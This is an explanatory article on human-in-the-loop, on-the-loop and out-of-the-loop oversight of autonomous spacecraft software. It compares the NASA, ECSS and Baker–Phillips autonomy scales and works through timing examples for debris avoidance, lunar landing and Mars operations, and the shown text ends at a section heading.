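# Human oversight levels for AI in space missions: in command, in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

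## The four levels of human oversight and how spacecraft are controlled

Human oversight levels describe who makes the final decision when software on a spacecraft is about to act. With a human in the loop, the software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can still stop or redirect it in time. With the human out of the loop, it acts before anyone could intervene. Human in command is a broader term, meaning that people decide whether a mission uses such software at all, where and within what limits, and can withdraw it. Engineers, lawyers and writers on autonomous weapons use these terms with slightly different definitions.

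On Earth, a supervisor can usually reach the machine. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) lists frequent human-in-the-loop oversight, fast links and easy maintenance among the assumptions that shaped AI on the ground. How much a space mission departs from those assumptions depends mostly on the spacecraft's distance from Earth and how often an antenna points at it.

### Telemetry, commands and the wait between them

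A spacecraft sends down telemetry, measurements such as temperatures, battery voltage, estimated position and software status. Controllers on the ground read the telemetry and send up commands. They usually send a stored command sequence rather than steering in real time. The sequence is a list of instructions, each set to run at a given time or when a condition is met. Controllers check it on the ground and transmit it all at once, and the onboard computer then works through it for hours or weeks without further commands from Earth.

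All of this traffic has to fit into contact windows, when a ground station can exchange signals with the spacecraft. A station can communicate with a satellite 400 km up for roughly ten minutes per pass. The satellite circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, but many of its orbits are out of the station's range because the Earth rotates beneath it. Operators increase contact time by using more stations or relay satellites. Missions to other planets have to share a small number of giant antennas, and a planet can block the signal while the spacecraft is behind it.

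Light delay, the time a radio signal needs to travel one way, adds to this. It equals the distance divided by the speed of light. The Brighter Side of News' *After 49 years in space Voyager 1 makes history reaching one light-day* gives 1.3 seconds for the Moon and about four hours from the Sun to Neptune. The other planetary values below were calculated the same way, with ranges because the planets' distances from the Earth change as they move.

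| Where the spacecraft is | Distance | One-way light delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, 400 km up | 400 km overhead, 2,300 km at the horizon | 1 to 8 milliseconds |
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Jupiter | 590 to 970 million km | 33 to 54 minutes |
| Saturn | 1.2 to 1.66 billion km | 67 to 92 minutes |
| Uranus | 2.6 to 3.2 billion km | 2.4 to 3 hours |
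| Neptune | 4.3 to 4.7 billion km | 4 to 4.4 hours |

The extreme case is Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977. It reached a distance of one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026 (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*). A signal from Earth now takes 24 hours to get there, and the reply takes another 24.

Suppose something goes wrong on board. The news waits for a contact window and travels for one light delay, people read it and decide, and their command may wait for another window before it travels back. The time from event to remedy is therefore

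*T* = *w*₁ + *L* + *h* + *w*₂ + *L*

where *L* is the one-way light delay, *h* the time people need, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the waits for an antenna. With Mars 12 minutes away, an antenna free throughout and a team that needs 10 minutes, *T* is 34 minutes. A satellite in low Earth orbit that has just dropped below the horizon of its only ground station can do worse than that: its light delay is negligible, but *w*₁ alone may exceed 80 minutes.

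Smith, Mott and Williams (2024) interviewed five professionals from the space robotics industry for *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*. One of them described a mission where the communication lag is an hour or more and the operations last a few minutes, so the robot has to do everything autonomously.

Even with an open link, people may not know what is happening on a spacecraft. Days before Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth, it stopped sending science and engineering data, but its carrier signal, the radio wave on which the data normally travel, kept arriving strongly, according to HeadTopics' *Voyager 1 Becomes First Spacecraft to Reach One Light-Day from Earth*. Controllers could use the carrier to help confirm where the probe was, but not to learn what the instruments were measuring or how the onboard systems were doing. A supervisor in that position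 may well be able to send a stop command but have no good grounds for deciding whether to send it.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

People often confuse automation with autonomy when describing what an onboard computer does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, distinguishes the two. Automation is a pre-programmed action triggered by a stimulus, typically in surroundings that do not change. The briefing's example is the automatic transmission of pictures from early weather satellites, and a stored command sequence also fits the definition. Autonomy is a degree of self-sufficiency from human control in less predictable surroundings, as when a robot reaches its target without being told where the obstacles will be. NASA's definition, which Smith and colleagues adopt,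 is similar and is based on achieving goals without external control.

AI is a family of techniques, and a system can use them without being autonomous or be autonomous without using them. NASA's ExoMiner, a neural network that validated 301 planets around other stars from a catalogue of candidate signals, produces results for astronomers and does not control a spacecraft. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system has about as much authority as any machine is given, but it contains no machine learning. A satellite that uses a trained model to choose which data to send first, when the link cannot carry everything, combines AI with autonomy.

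Within AI there is a further division that matters for anyone who has to supervise it. Rule-based software follows instructions that engineers wrote. Expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement mostly through if–then rules, have existed since the 1970s, and NASA's Johnson Space Center began developing a tool for building them in 1985. An engineer can read such a rule and work out when it will apply. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. ("Learned" does not mean "still learning": a model can train on Earth and fly with every parameter frozen.)

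Hobbs and Li describe a controller that takes a spacecraft's position and velocity and outputs a thrust command. If the controller is a neural network, engineers can look up every number inside it, but the numbers interact in such complicated ways that the network is effectively a black box to a human user. Someone who must approve a burn can trace a rule-based system's proposal back to the rule that produced it, but with a learned component they have to rely on any explanation the designers added.

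The oversight levels apply to both kinds. A ten-line rule that fires a thruster without human approval leaves people as far out of the loop as a neural network that does the same. The term "AI" doesn't clearly separate the two kinds either, because the US legal definition that Frakes and colleagues quote covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. A lot of traditional flight software would meet that definition.

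### One thruster firing, four terms

Take an orbiter at Mars with a light delay of 12 minutes. Its navigation software estimates that the orbit has drifted and calculates a correction: fire two thrusters for 40 seconds. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

With a human in the loop, the software sends the proposed burn to Earth and waits. A controller checks it and transmits an approval, and the thrusters fire once the approval arrives. If the controller is busy or the antenna is serving another mission, the orbit keeps drifting.

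With a human on the loop, the software notifies the controller that it will start a burn at 18:00 and does so unless someone intervenes. The controller follows the telemetry and can cancel or change the burn. Because signals take 12 minutes each way, a cancellation has to leave Earth by 17:48. Even if the controller decides instantly, the decision can draw only on telemetry that left the spacecraft by 17:36. If no antenna is free before 17:48, the controller cannot stop the burn and is therefore not on the loop for it, even if the mission documents say otherwise.

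With humans out of the loop, the software detects the drift while the orbiter is behind Mars and starts a correction burn a minute later. Operators learn of the burn afterwards and can order a second one to undo it, or change the software for next time, but they can't recover the propellant already used.

Human in command applies to all of these. Months earlier, the people responsible for the mission decided that the navigation software may fire thrusters by itself. They also set its operating limits: how long it may fire them, in which mission phases, and how much propellant it must leave in the tank. They can tighten these limits or withdraw the permission.

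Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal role. With a human in the loop, the process yields no effective decision without that person's contribution, whereas a human on the loop can redirect a process that is able to run without them. A person whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore in the loop even if approval has become routine, and a person who watches closely but chooses not to interfere is still on the loop. Older numbered scales of automation treat the change from "acts if approved" to "acts unless vetoed" as one more increment, which in Baum and Laux's view hides a difference in kind.

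Stored sequences are slightly awkward to classify. A burn run from a sequence resembles the out-of-the-loop firing because nobody can stop it at short notice. But people chose the burn and its timing, and the computer only started it at the set time, so it is probably best to treat this as a human decision that took effect later. The levels start to matter once the software itself decides whether, when or how to fire.

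The levels of oversight also apply to individual decisions, not to a whole vehicle. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Similarly, the Mars orbiter could wait for approval before every large burn but point its antenna without asking.

### Where the definitions disagree

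The terms originated outside space engineering. Smith and colleagues took theirs from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot needs a human command to perform an action. With a human on the loop, the robot acts independently under human oversight, and a person can veto the action. Hobbs and Li, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, also define "in the loop" to mean that no action happens without a human's approval.

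The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines in the loop differently, as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The quotation comes from a law firm's summary, Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. On a literal reading, the orbiter that fires at 18:00 unless someone cancels has a human in the loop, because people can intervene every time it decides on a burn. It does not have one by the definitions in either aerospace paper. The group also thought intervention in every cycle was often impossible or undesirable, which suggests it had something demanding in mind, but its definition requires only that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision.

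Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, confuses matters further by paraphrasing the same definition as human intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, rather than in every decision cycle. A decision cycle on a spacecraft may last a second, while a lifecycle runs from design to retirement. An engineer could take part in every stage of the lifecycle without ever approving an engine burn.

The meaning of "on the loop" varies even more. The EU group used it to mean human intervention during the design cycle and monitoring of the system in operation, which does not guarantee that the person monitoring can stop the system. Hobbs and Li describe a human who receives status updates and gives guidance while the software acts independently. They do not mention a veto, but Smith and colleagues do. The difference matters because someone who receives telemetry but cannot get a command back in time can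 only observe.

Baum and Laux extend human on the loop beyond its synchronous form, in which a person can intervene before the output takes effect. They add an asynchronous form, in which people review logs afterwards and correct future behaviour, and an anticipatory form, in which people set constraints beforehand and can revise them. They acknowledge that only the synchronous form can change a decision in progress. Under their definition, the burn behind Mars is on the loop if people set its limits and can revise them later. Under Hobbs and Li's definition, the same burn is out of the loop, because that category allows some initial human guidance.

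| The same burn | European Commission guidelines | Hobbs and Li | Smith and colleagues | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only after approval | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop |
| Fires at 18:00 unless a person cancels | In the loop, read literally | On the loop | On the loop | On the loop (synchronous) |
| Fires out of contact, within limits people set earlier | Arguably on the loop, if people shaped the design and monitor operation | Out of the loop | No term given | On the loop (anticipatory), if people can revise the limits |

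For a spacecraft, the stricter reading of "in the loop" is the safer one to write into mission rules. It requires human approval before a burn, so the thrusters don't fire if the link fails. The looser reading requires only that people be able to intervene while the link works, so the software could still fire the thrusters after losing contact. "On the loop" should be defined just as strictly, to mean that people have a real chance to stop or redirect a particular burn before it takes effect. Otherwise the label covers cases in which nobody could have intervened.

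Researchers disagree even about the top row of the table. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by how much the human's answer can change the result. They use the term "trivial monitoring" for a route planner that offers a driver a single route to accept or reject, and they match that category to a human on the loop who can only stop the process. By the same logic, a controller who can only approve or reject the 40-second burn has a weak role, although Hobbs and Li would count the controller as fully in the loop. The controller would have a stronger role if they could pick from several burns, and the strongest if they worked out the timing, the thrusters and the target orbit with the software, step by step. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue that this kind of back-and-forth has the greatest potential for safety, but they are not writing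 about space, where signal delay slows each exchange. At 12 minutes each way, five exchanges take two hours, not counting time to think.

### Why human in command is not a fourth step

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, attributes the basic difference between the three EU models (in the loop, on the loop and in command) to the degree of human engagement. Kramer Levin likewise calls them different degrees of oversight.

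The EU group itself defines human in command, in Pinsent Masons' summary, as being able to oversee the system's overall activity and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. Chiodo and colleagues say that humans in command determine the system's high-level functioning. Both definitions concern how the system is used, while the other three terms apply to individual decisions, such as an engine burn. Deciding how to use the system includes choosing which of those three applies to that burn.

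In practice, a person can also have one kind of control without the other, so the two are not points on one scale. A mission director who lets the software fire the engine unsupervised behind Mars is fully in command but has no part in the burn. A controller may approve every burn but have no power to withdraw the software, because someone else holds that authority. Human in command therefore has no fixed place above or below human on the loop, and it can be present or absent at any of the other levels. Hobbs and Li include something like human in command in their definition of an autonomous system, which acts on authority that a human has delegated and bounded. They give this definition before they distinguish between in, on and out of the loop.

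The ranking has some merit, because people do become less involved in each burn as they move from approving burns to supervising them to setting rules for them. On a distant mission, they may only be able to set rules. But an accurate description of that mission must say both that people are in command of the software and that they are out of the loop for the burn. A mission plan that states only the first part sounds reassuring but omits that nobody can stop the thrusters. Withdrawing permission would not stop a 40-second burn either, because that command can only be sent during a contact window and then takes 12 minutes to reach Mars.

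## Grading each decision in a mission separately

Oversight levels apply to individual decisions, so if a whole spacecraft is called "autonomous" or given one overall number, a controller can't tell which of its actions they can still stop. The alternative is to list the mission's decisions and grade each one. Engineers have built several scales that help with this, though none corresponds exactly to in, on and out of the loop.

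### Making the list

A decision here is any choice by software or a person that changes what the spacecraft does. On a European spacecraft, the flight software already contains part of the information needed to list these decisions. *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11, 2025) is the current standard on how controllable a spacecraft must be, published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. It requires that controllers on the ground can enable and disable each autonomous function individually. The spacecraft must also be able to report every monitoring check it runs on itself, including the quantity it watches, the threshold and whether the check is active. An engineer can start the list from that report, then add the procedures that onboard events can start and the decisions controllers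 make themselves.

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, graded decisions separately while designing prototype flight management software at NASA's Johnson Space Center for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crewed vehicle. They identified 137 functions: 55 before launch, 23 during ascent, 33 in orbit and 26 during entry. Some functions recur across phases, such as monitoring the vehicle's systems, which is listed separately for pre-launch, ascent and entry because the time available and the consequences of a mistake differ.

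How finely to divide a mission into decisions is partly a matter of taste. A workable test is to ask who could stop each listed decision, and by when. If the answer is "it depends", the entry probably contains two decisions.

### Four stages inside one decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a single decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

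When a satellite may have to dodge a piece of debris, people or software must collect position measurements (gathering), estimate the chance of a collision (analysing), pick a burn or decide against one (choosing) and fire the thrusters (acting). Software might do all of the gathering and analysing but none of the choosing or acting.

The oversight level depends on what happens between choosing an action and carrying it out, but the earlier stages affect how well a person can judge whether to approve it. If software discards half the measurements and displays only its conclusion, the controller who has to approve the burn is formally in the loop but has very little to check the proposal against.

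Older scales combined the stages of a decision into a single ranking. Sheridan's ten-level scale of 1992 begins with a computer that offers no help and ends with one that ignores the human. Proud and colleagues noticed that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the choice, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the computer carries it out. The scale has no obvious place for a spacecraft on which people choose every manoeuvre but can't cancel one after choosing it.

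### NASA's function-by-function scale

Proud and colleagues therefore gave each stage its own scale of eight levels. They named the stages observe, orient, decide and act, after a model of human decision-making that the US military strategist John Boyd developed. The act scale bears most directly on oversight:

- At level 1 only a human can execute the decision, and at level 2 the human executes it with the computer as a backup.
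- At level 3 the computer executes after a human approves.
- At levels 4 and 5 the computer gives the human a limited time to veto. That time is fixed in advance at level 4 and varies with the situation at level 5.
- At levels 6 and 7 the computer executes first and allows an override afterwards. It always informs the human at level 6, but at level 7 only if the context requires it.
- At level 8 it executes and allows no human interaction.

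At the low end of the observe scale, a human gathers all the data. At level 5, the computer displays only filtered data, and at level 8 it displays nothing. If a function were at act level 3 and the matching observe function at level 8, a person would have the right to approve an action but would not see the measurements behind it.

To pick a level for each function, the team filled in a 35-question form that produced two numbers. One is the highest level at which people would trust the function, and the other is the level that gives the best balance of cost and benefit. The lower of the two sets the grade. The scores for a pad abort, which gets the crew away from a failing rocket before launch, show how one decision spreads across the stages:

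| Stage of the pad abort | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: monitor the situation | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Orient: evaluate it | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide: choose whether to abort | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Act: carry out the abort | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

With an act score between 6 and 7, people would be out of the loop for the abort itself and could override it only afterwards. But there is some reason to doubt these figures. Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the questionnaire against the scales, and they cautioned that the scores could only rank functions relative to one another. Of the 30 observe functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, probably more because of the scoring formula than the functions themselves.

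Comparisons between stages are also unreliable. Proud and colleagues report that the decide functions tended to be the least autonomous, yet every decide function in the ascent phase scored higher than every observe function. They also warn that a 5 on one scale does not carry the same costs or training needs as a 5 on another, so neither ranking supports a firm conclusion. Asking about each stage separately seems sounder than relying on the exact scores.

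NASA kept this approach for its next crewed vehicle. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes FLOAAT, a function-specific tool that NASA created to find the right levels of autonomy and automation for a crewed vehicle. The study focuses on the Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to be able to rendezvous and dock automatically.

### The European execution levels

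ECSS instead grades how much of the plan originates on board during normal operations. At E1, the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, and the spacecraft stores only a few commands for safety. At E2, the spacecraft follows a schedule the ground loaded beforehand. At E3, events on board can start stored procedures. At E4, the spacecraft replans its own activities to reach goals. ECSS (2008) also graded fault handling, as F1 and F2, but the 2025 revision dropped both.

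None of the four levels specifies whether a person approves anything. An E4 spacecraft could send each new plan to Earth and wait for a reply, which would put a human in the loop, or it could carry out the plan immediately. E3 is just as broad, because the standard allows an onboard event to trigger any command the ground could send. A satellite that switches on a heater when a battery gets cold is operating at E3, and so is one that fires its main engine in response to a sensor reading.

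The standard covers human authority in a separate clause. In 2008 the clause required the ground to be able to override any autonomous function. The current version requires the ability to enable and disable each function, and in normal modes a function that the ground has disabled stays off until the ground enables it again. This puts humans in command of each function, since a team can withdraw permission for one and leave the rest running. It doesn't put humans on the loop, because neither version sets a deadline for the ground's command to take effect.

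### Baker and Phillips's six levels

In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), Daniel Baker of the defence company BlueHalo and Sean Phillips of the US Air Force Research Laboratory grade the whole spacecraft from 0 to 5, using a scale modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At Level 1, the software reports the spacecraft's situation to the ground. At Level 2, it also forecasts risks and proposes fixes, but the ground has to initiate any action. At Level 4, it carries out plans for the whole mission and reports what it did. At Level 5, it also sets the mission's parameters, and ground systems check on it occasionally.

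Level 0, the lowest level of autonomy, describes a spacecraft that the ground commands completely. Even this spacecraft puts itself into safe mode, the minimal state that preserves power, temperature and communication, when it detects an anomaly. It makes that decision with humans out of the loop, and the decision interrupts the mission. Teams have usually overlooked safe mode when they claim that a person approves everything their spacecraft does.

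Level 3 can apply two oversight levels to the same spacecraft at the same time. The software may act on its own plans for dealing with faults and risks, but it has to send mission-level plans to the ground and wait for approval. For example, the spacecraft can switch off an overheating camera without approval, but if it works out a better sequence of targets for next week, it needs permission to use it.

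### A command from the ground may not come from a person

Baker and Phillips also propose a separate scale, with the same six steps, for the ground segment, meaning the stations and computers on Earth that communicate with the spacecraft. At ground Level 2, software proposes actions and people initiate them. At ground Level 4, software reads the telemetry, decides which commands to send, sends them and reports to people, who check its decisions on a regular schedule. The level depends on whether a human or a machine does this work, not on the form of the commands.

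The two scales can combine so that a spacecraft waits for ground approval as designed, yet no person reviews its proposal. A Level 2 spacecraft detects a risk, proposes a remedy and does nothing until the ground replies. If the ground segment is at Level 4, a computer there can assess the proposal and approve it within seconds. Mission rules that require "ground approval" or "ground control" allow this. A rule meant to require a person should name the role, for example the flight controller on duty.

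### How the scales map onto in, on and out of the loop

The table uses the stricter readings of "in the loop" and "on the loop".

| Scale and level | What happens | Nearest oversight level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS E1 | The ground commands in real time | In the loop | The software proposes nothing, so this is manual control |
| ECSS E2 | The spacecraft runs a stored schedule | None | People decided earlier, and the decision takes effect later |
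| ECSS E3 | Onboard events start procedures | Out of the loop | On the loop if a person can stop that response in time |
| ECSS E4 | The spacecraft replans towards goals | Out of the loop | In the loop if each plan waits for a person's approval |
| Baker and Phillips, spacecraft 0–1 | The ground decides almost everything | In the loop | Manual control again, and entry into safe mode is out of the loop |
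| Spacecraft 2 | The software proposes, the ground initiates | In the loop | Fails if ground software initiates |
| Spacecraft 3 | It acts alone on faults and submits mission plans | Out for faults, in for plans | No single level fits |
| Spacecraft 4 | It executes mission plans and reports | On or out of the loop | Depends on whether anyone can stop a plan in time |
| Spacecraft 5 | It sets its own mission parameters | Out of the loop | Occasional monitoring may come too late to intervene |
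| Baker and Phillips, ground 0–2 | People initiate the commands | In the loop | Covers only commands from Earth, not what the spacecraft does by itself |
| Ground 3 | Ground software handles faults alone and submits mission plans | Out for faults, in for plans | No single level fits |
| Ground 4–5 | Ground software decides, people monitor | On or out of the loop | The spacecraft may be "waiting for approval" throughout |
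| NASA act 1–2 | A human executes | In the loop | Manual control |
| NASA act 3 | The computer executes after approval | In the loop | Good match |
| NASA act 4–5 | The computer executes unless a human vetoes | On the loop | Fails if the veto can't arrive in time |
| NASA act 6–7 | The computer executes, and an override can follow | Out of the loop | Closer to on the loop if the action is long enough to interrupt |
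| NASA act 8 | The computer executes with no human interaction | Out of the loop | Good match |
| NASA observe, orient and decide | People and software share the earlier stages | None | These levels affect how informed an approval or veto is |

The best matches are on NASA's act scale, the only one designed around approval and veto. But NASA designed it for a crewed vehicle, where the person with the veto may be on board. An astronaut there could use a 30-second veto, but if the spacecraft were at Mars, the veto would expire before a controller on Earth could respond.

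Manual control is hard to place on any of the scales because, as with stored sequences, the software isn't choosing anything. Mission documents should probably call it a "human decision" rather than use any of the three terms.

Level numbers aren't comparable between scales either. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) reviews earlier scales and counts four levels in the European standard (ECSS), seven in a NASA report on navigation and nine in a scheme for clusters of small satellites. Another scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has eleven, but its summary chart distinguishes only about five. "Level 4" means goal-driven replanning on the ECSS scale, full automation on Baker and Phillips's own scale and a fixed time to veto on NASA's act scale.

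### The case against levels

In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that levels of autonomy were of little use to designers and recommended that the department stop debating their definitions. One reason was that the scales focus on the computer, although what matters is how well the computer and its operator work together. Another was that a machine performs many functions, some delegated and some not, so it can be at several levels at once and change between them during a mission. The board wanted designers to assign each function explicitly to people or software, and to reconsider the assignment for each phase of the mission.

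Baker and Phillips do not address the board's argument, but they concede much of it. They regard autonomy as a continuous scale, admit that their descriptions contain undefined terms, and write that the levels provide "little help to designers or builders of autonomous systems". They intend the levels for explaining a satellite's abilities to lawmakers, officials and the public, and expect them to be useful in marketing.

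This is a reasonable defence of a rough vocabulary, since a legislator who has never seen a command sequence can grasp the difference between Level 1 and Level 5. But the same legislator is likely to assume that a person approves a Level 2 spacecraft's actions, which is false if the ground segment is automated. The levels communicate well only if people quote the ground segment's level along with the spacecraft's.

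Grading each decision separately avoids the board's objection about simultaneous levels. Proud and colleagues made the same point in 2003, writing that a system can't be defined as autonomous or not autonomous, only by the levels of its functions. The complaint about teamwork is harder to answer, because a grade records who may approve or veto an action, and a team can get every grade right and still give its controllers a display they can't use.

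### Six decisions on an Earth-observation satellite

Consider an invented satellite in low Earth orbit that photographs floods and volcanoes and has a single ground station. Its operators might grade six of its decisions like this:

| Decision | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting | Oversight level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which images to send first | Software | Software | Software | Software | Out of the loop |
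| Whether to photograph a new flood again | Software | Software | Software | Software | Out of the loop, within operating limits |
| Whether to enter safe mode | Software | Software | Software | Software | Out of the loop |
| Whether to leave safe mode | Software and people | People | Software proposes, a controller approves | Software | In the loop |
| Whether to start the final burn that brings the satellite down | Software and people | Software and people | Software proposes, a controller approves | Software | In the loop |
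| Whether to dodge debris | Ground tracking and onboard navigation | Software | Software | Software, unless a controller cancels | On the loop if a contact window allows, otherwise out |

The flood decision has a precedent in an experiment on the American satellite Earth Observing-1, described by Casasco (2026) in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*. The satellite's onboard software detected eruptions, floods and the break-up of ice. One program analysed the images, a second planned a response within the spacecraft's constraints, and a third turned the plan into detailed commands. These programs correspond closely to analysing, choosing and acting, so operators who wanted more control could in principle have added an approval step between the second and the third.

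ECSS requires recovery from safe mode to be "under ground control". The operators of this satellite go further and require a human controller to approve it, which rules out an automated go-ahead from the ground station.

The satellite's last burn probably needs another entry. Casasco notes that engineers want more autonomy during a controlled descent because they don't know the upper atmosphere well and want a more accurate re-entry. A controller can approve the start of the burn, but the steering corrections during it may have to be made without approval.

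No single label fits this satellite. Replanning observations around a flood would make it E4. On Baker and Phillips's scale, photographing the flood without permission looks like Level 4, and waiting for approval of the final burn looks like Level 3.

The grade for debris avoidance can change during the day. Suppose the ground station has contact with the satellite at 14:20 and 15:55, and not again until after midnight. At 14:20 the satellite reports that it will fire its thrusters at 21:00 to avoid a fragment. Controllers have about an hour and a half to check the calculation and can cancel the burn during the 15:55 pass, so they are on the loop. If the satellite's navigation revises its estimate of the orbit at 18:00 and the software replaces the burn with a different one, controllers will not learn of the change before the thrusters fire. The mission rules have to state in advance whether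 the software may make the second burn or must keep to the one controllers have already seen.

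## Choosing a level by time, consequence and workload

Controllers could cancel the satellite's 21:00 burn only if its next contact with the ground came in time. The same constraint applies to any decision, and it can rule out an oversight level before anyone weighs the risks.

### The time test

Engineers who design fault protection think of a failure as a race between the spreading effects of the fault and the response to it. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues explain that the response works if it finishes before those effects reach something the mission needs. The response time includes detection, diagnosis and decision. NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012) lists an analysis of this "timing race" among the studies that inform a design.

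If a person on Earth makes the decision, the race also includes the radio link. Adding the spacecraft's own delays to the earlier formula for *T* gives the condition under which a person can intervene:

*A* > *d* + *w*₁ + *L* + *h* + *w*₂ + *L* + *x*

*A* is the time before the action becomes irreversible, *d* is the time needed to detect that something needs attention, and *x* is the time a command takes to take effect once it arrives. As before, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the waits for an antenna, *L* is the one-way light delay, and *h* is the time people need.

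*A* ends at different points for approvals and vetoes. An approval has to arrive while the action can still help, whereas a veto has to arrive while people can still undo the action, which may be long after it starts. For example, if a heater on a Mars orbiter must come on within a minute, it can't wait for approval from Earth. But if leaving it on does no harm for several hours, controllers have time to switch it off.

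The team should use the worst delays it reasonably expects, because an average wait for an antenna understates the wait on a night when the station is busy. Johnson and colleagues express the result as a probability that the response finishes in time.

### A debris warning in low Earth orbit

For each close approach, ESA typically receives about three warning messages a day for a week, according to *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (2020). According to *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024), ESA's debris office usually alerts the control team two days before the approach, and the final decision comes one day before.

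ESA's *Anatomy of a debris incident* (2017) gives the timings for one collision warning. On 24 January 2017 controllers learned that in 39 hours a 15 cm fragment of an old satellite would pass dangerously close to Swarm-B, which measures Earth's magnetic field. Only two contact windows remained before then. Fifteen hours before the encounter, controllers uploaded commands for a 44-second burn. The satellite would carry out the burn by itself, out of contact, starting about 45 minutes before the fragment passed.

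During the same contact, the satellite sent down fresh GPS data, and new radar tracking of the fragment arrived that morning. The collision risk turned out to be well below the mission's limit, and after a meeting at 10:40 GMT the team cancelled the burn.

From upload to burn, the team had about 14 hours. Light delay took milliseconds of that and the people about two and a half hours, so everything depended on having another contact window in which to remove the commands. Without one, the satellite would have fired its thrusters for nothing. (People had designed this burn, but the arithmetic would be the same if software had chosen it.)

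The margin can be much smaller. According to ESA's *Swarm dodges collision during climb to escape Sun's wrath* (2022), the team for another Swarm satellite got eight hours' notice in June 2022, instead of the usual 24 or more, and planned and carried out the manoeuvre in four. *Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) considers warnings only a few orbits ahead. Three orbits take about four and a half hours, so even the Swarm team would have only about half an hour to spare.

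Deciding earlier gives operators more time to act but less data on which to base the decision. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) assumes a cut-off 24 hours before the closest approach, which leaves plenty of time but excludes roughly the last three messages. For Swarm-B, that would have meant deciding before the decisive tracking data arrived. Operators often wait for better data instead, and *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) notes that this frequently leaves just a few hours for final analysis, approval and upload.

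### On the Moon and at Mars

At the Moon, a signal takes only 1.3 seconds each way, so human thinking time matters more than distance. Controllers can easily approve or refuse the start of a descent, because the lander can stay in orbit while they discuss it. Close to the ground they have far less time. In an invented example, a lander is sinking at 2 metres a second when its camera first picks out a boulder from a height of 40 metres, and it must start moving sideways before it drops below 20 metres. That leaves 10 seconds. If image processing takes 1 second, the two signals 2.6, the controller 8 and the thrusters 0.5, the total is 12.1 seconds and the correction comes too late. If the controller needed only 5 seconds, the total would be 9.1 seconds and the correction would come in time.

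For a Mars rover, the choice of level depends heavily on whether the rover can stop. When a signal takes 12 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, an answer takes 34 minutes on the assumptions used earlier. A rover driving at 2 metres a minute, roughly the pace of NASA's Perseverance when it steers itself, covers 68 metres in that time. It would reach soft sand 10 metres ahead in five minutes, but it can stop short and wait, which makes *A* as long as the team likes. Waiting uses up driving time, possibly the rest of the day if the next contact is tomorrow.

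Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground in February 2021, when signals took a little over 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time news of its entry arrived, the rover had been on the surface for about four minutes. Even with Mars at its closest, a signal's round trip would take six of the seven minutes, and people still couldn't call off the landing, because a capsule can't stop once it enters the atmosphere.

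| Decision | Time available | Time needed | Can people on Earth intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge debris, as Swarm did in 2022 | 8 hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| Dodge debris with three orbits' warning | About 4.5 hours | 4 hours | Barely |
| Sidestep a boulder during a lunar landing (invented figures) | 10 seconds | 12.1 seconds | No |
| Steer a Mars rover around sand 10 metres ahead | 5 minutes, or unlimited if it stops | 34 minutes | Only if it stops |
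| Correct a Mars entry | 7 minutes | More than 22 minutes | No |

A crew on board would remove the light delay and the waits for an antenna, but *h* might grow. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) points out that astronauts on the International Space Station rely on a large team of experts on the ground to solve safety-critical problems in real time. A crew on the way to Mars won't have that real-time help.

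### Severity, reversibility and verification

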